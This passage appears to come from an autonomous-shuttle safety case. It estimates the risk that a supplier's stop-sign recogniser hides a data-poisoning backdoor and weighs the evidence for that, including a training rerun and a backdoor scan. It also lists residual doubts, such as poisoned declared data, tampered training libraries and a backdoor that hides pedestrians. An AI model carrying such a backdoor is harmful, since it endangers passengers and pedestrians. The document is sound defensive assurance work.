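The table shows how much the claim depends on the main pieces of evidence. Each figure is the expected failure rate divided by the rate in the claim, so the claim fails if the figure is above 1. The figures leave out any benefit from the label checks, because nobody has measured how many poisoned images they would catch.

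| Evidence the assessor accepts | Probability of a backdoor | Braking rule 1 in 1,000 imperfect | Braking rule 1 in 10,000 imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun and scan | 0.06% | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Rerun only | 0.6% | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Neither | 1% | 17 | 1.7 |

If the assessor doesn't count the scan as evidence, the claim still barely holds with the better braking rule. An assessor might disregard the scan when the supplier could have tested its model on similar scanners. With the weaker rule, the claim holds only if every condition is favorable.

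Remaining doubt:

- The 1% is a judgement that no test has confirmed. If the true figure were 10%, with the same split between attackers, the better braking rule would meet the claim only with both the rerun and the scan.
- The rerun can't reveal poisoned images that were in the declared dataset, or tampering in a training library that the supplier and auditor both used.
- The claim is an average. There is about a 6 in 100 million chance that the recogniser has a backdoor and the braking rule is also imperfect. The shuttle could then have a dangerous failure every 560 miles.
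- The claim doesn't cover temporary stop signs. Staff must add them to the map or suspend the service.
- The case makes no numerical claim about a backdoor that hides pedestrians, because no simple channel can replace the recogniser there. The operator proposes a low speed limit, a radar brake and an attendant on board, and the approving authority has to decide whether that is enough.

The operator withdraws the claim if the supplier changes the model, if anyone finds poisoned images in its training data, or if the camera misses a mapped stop sign and investigators can't explain why.
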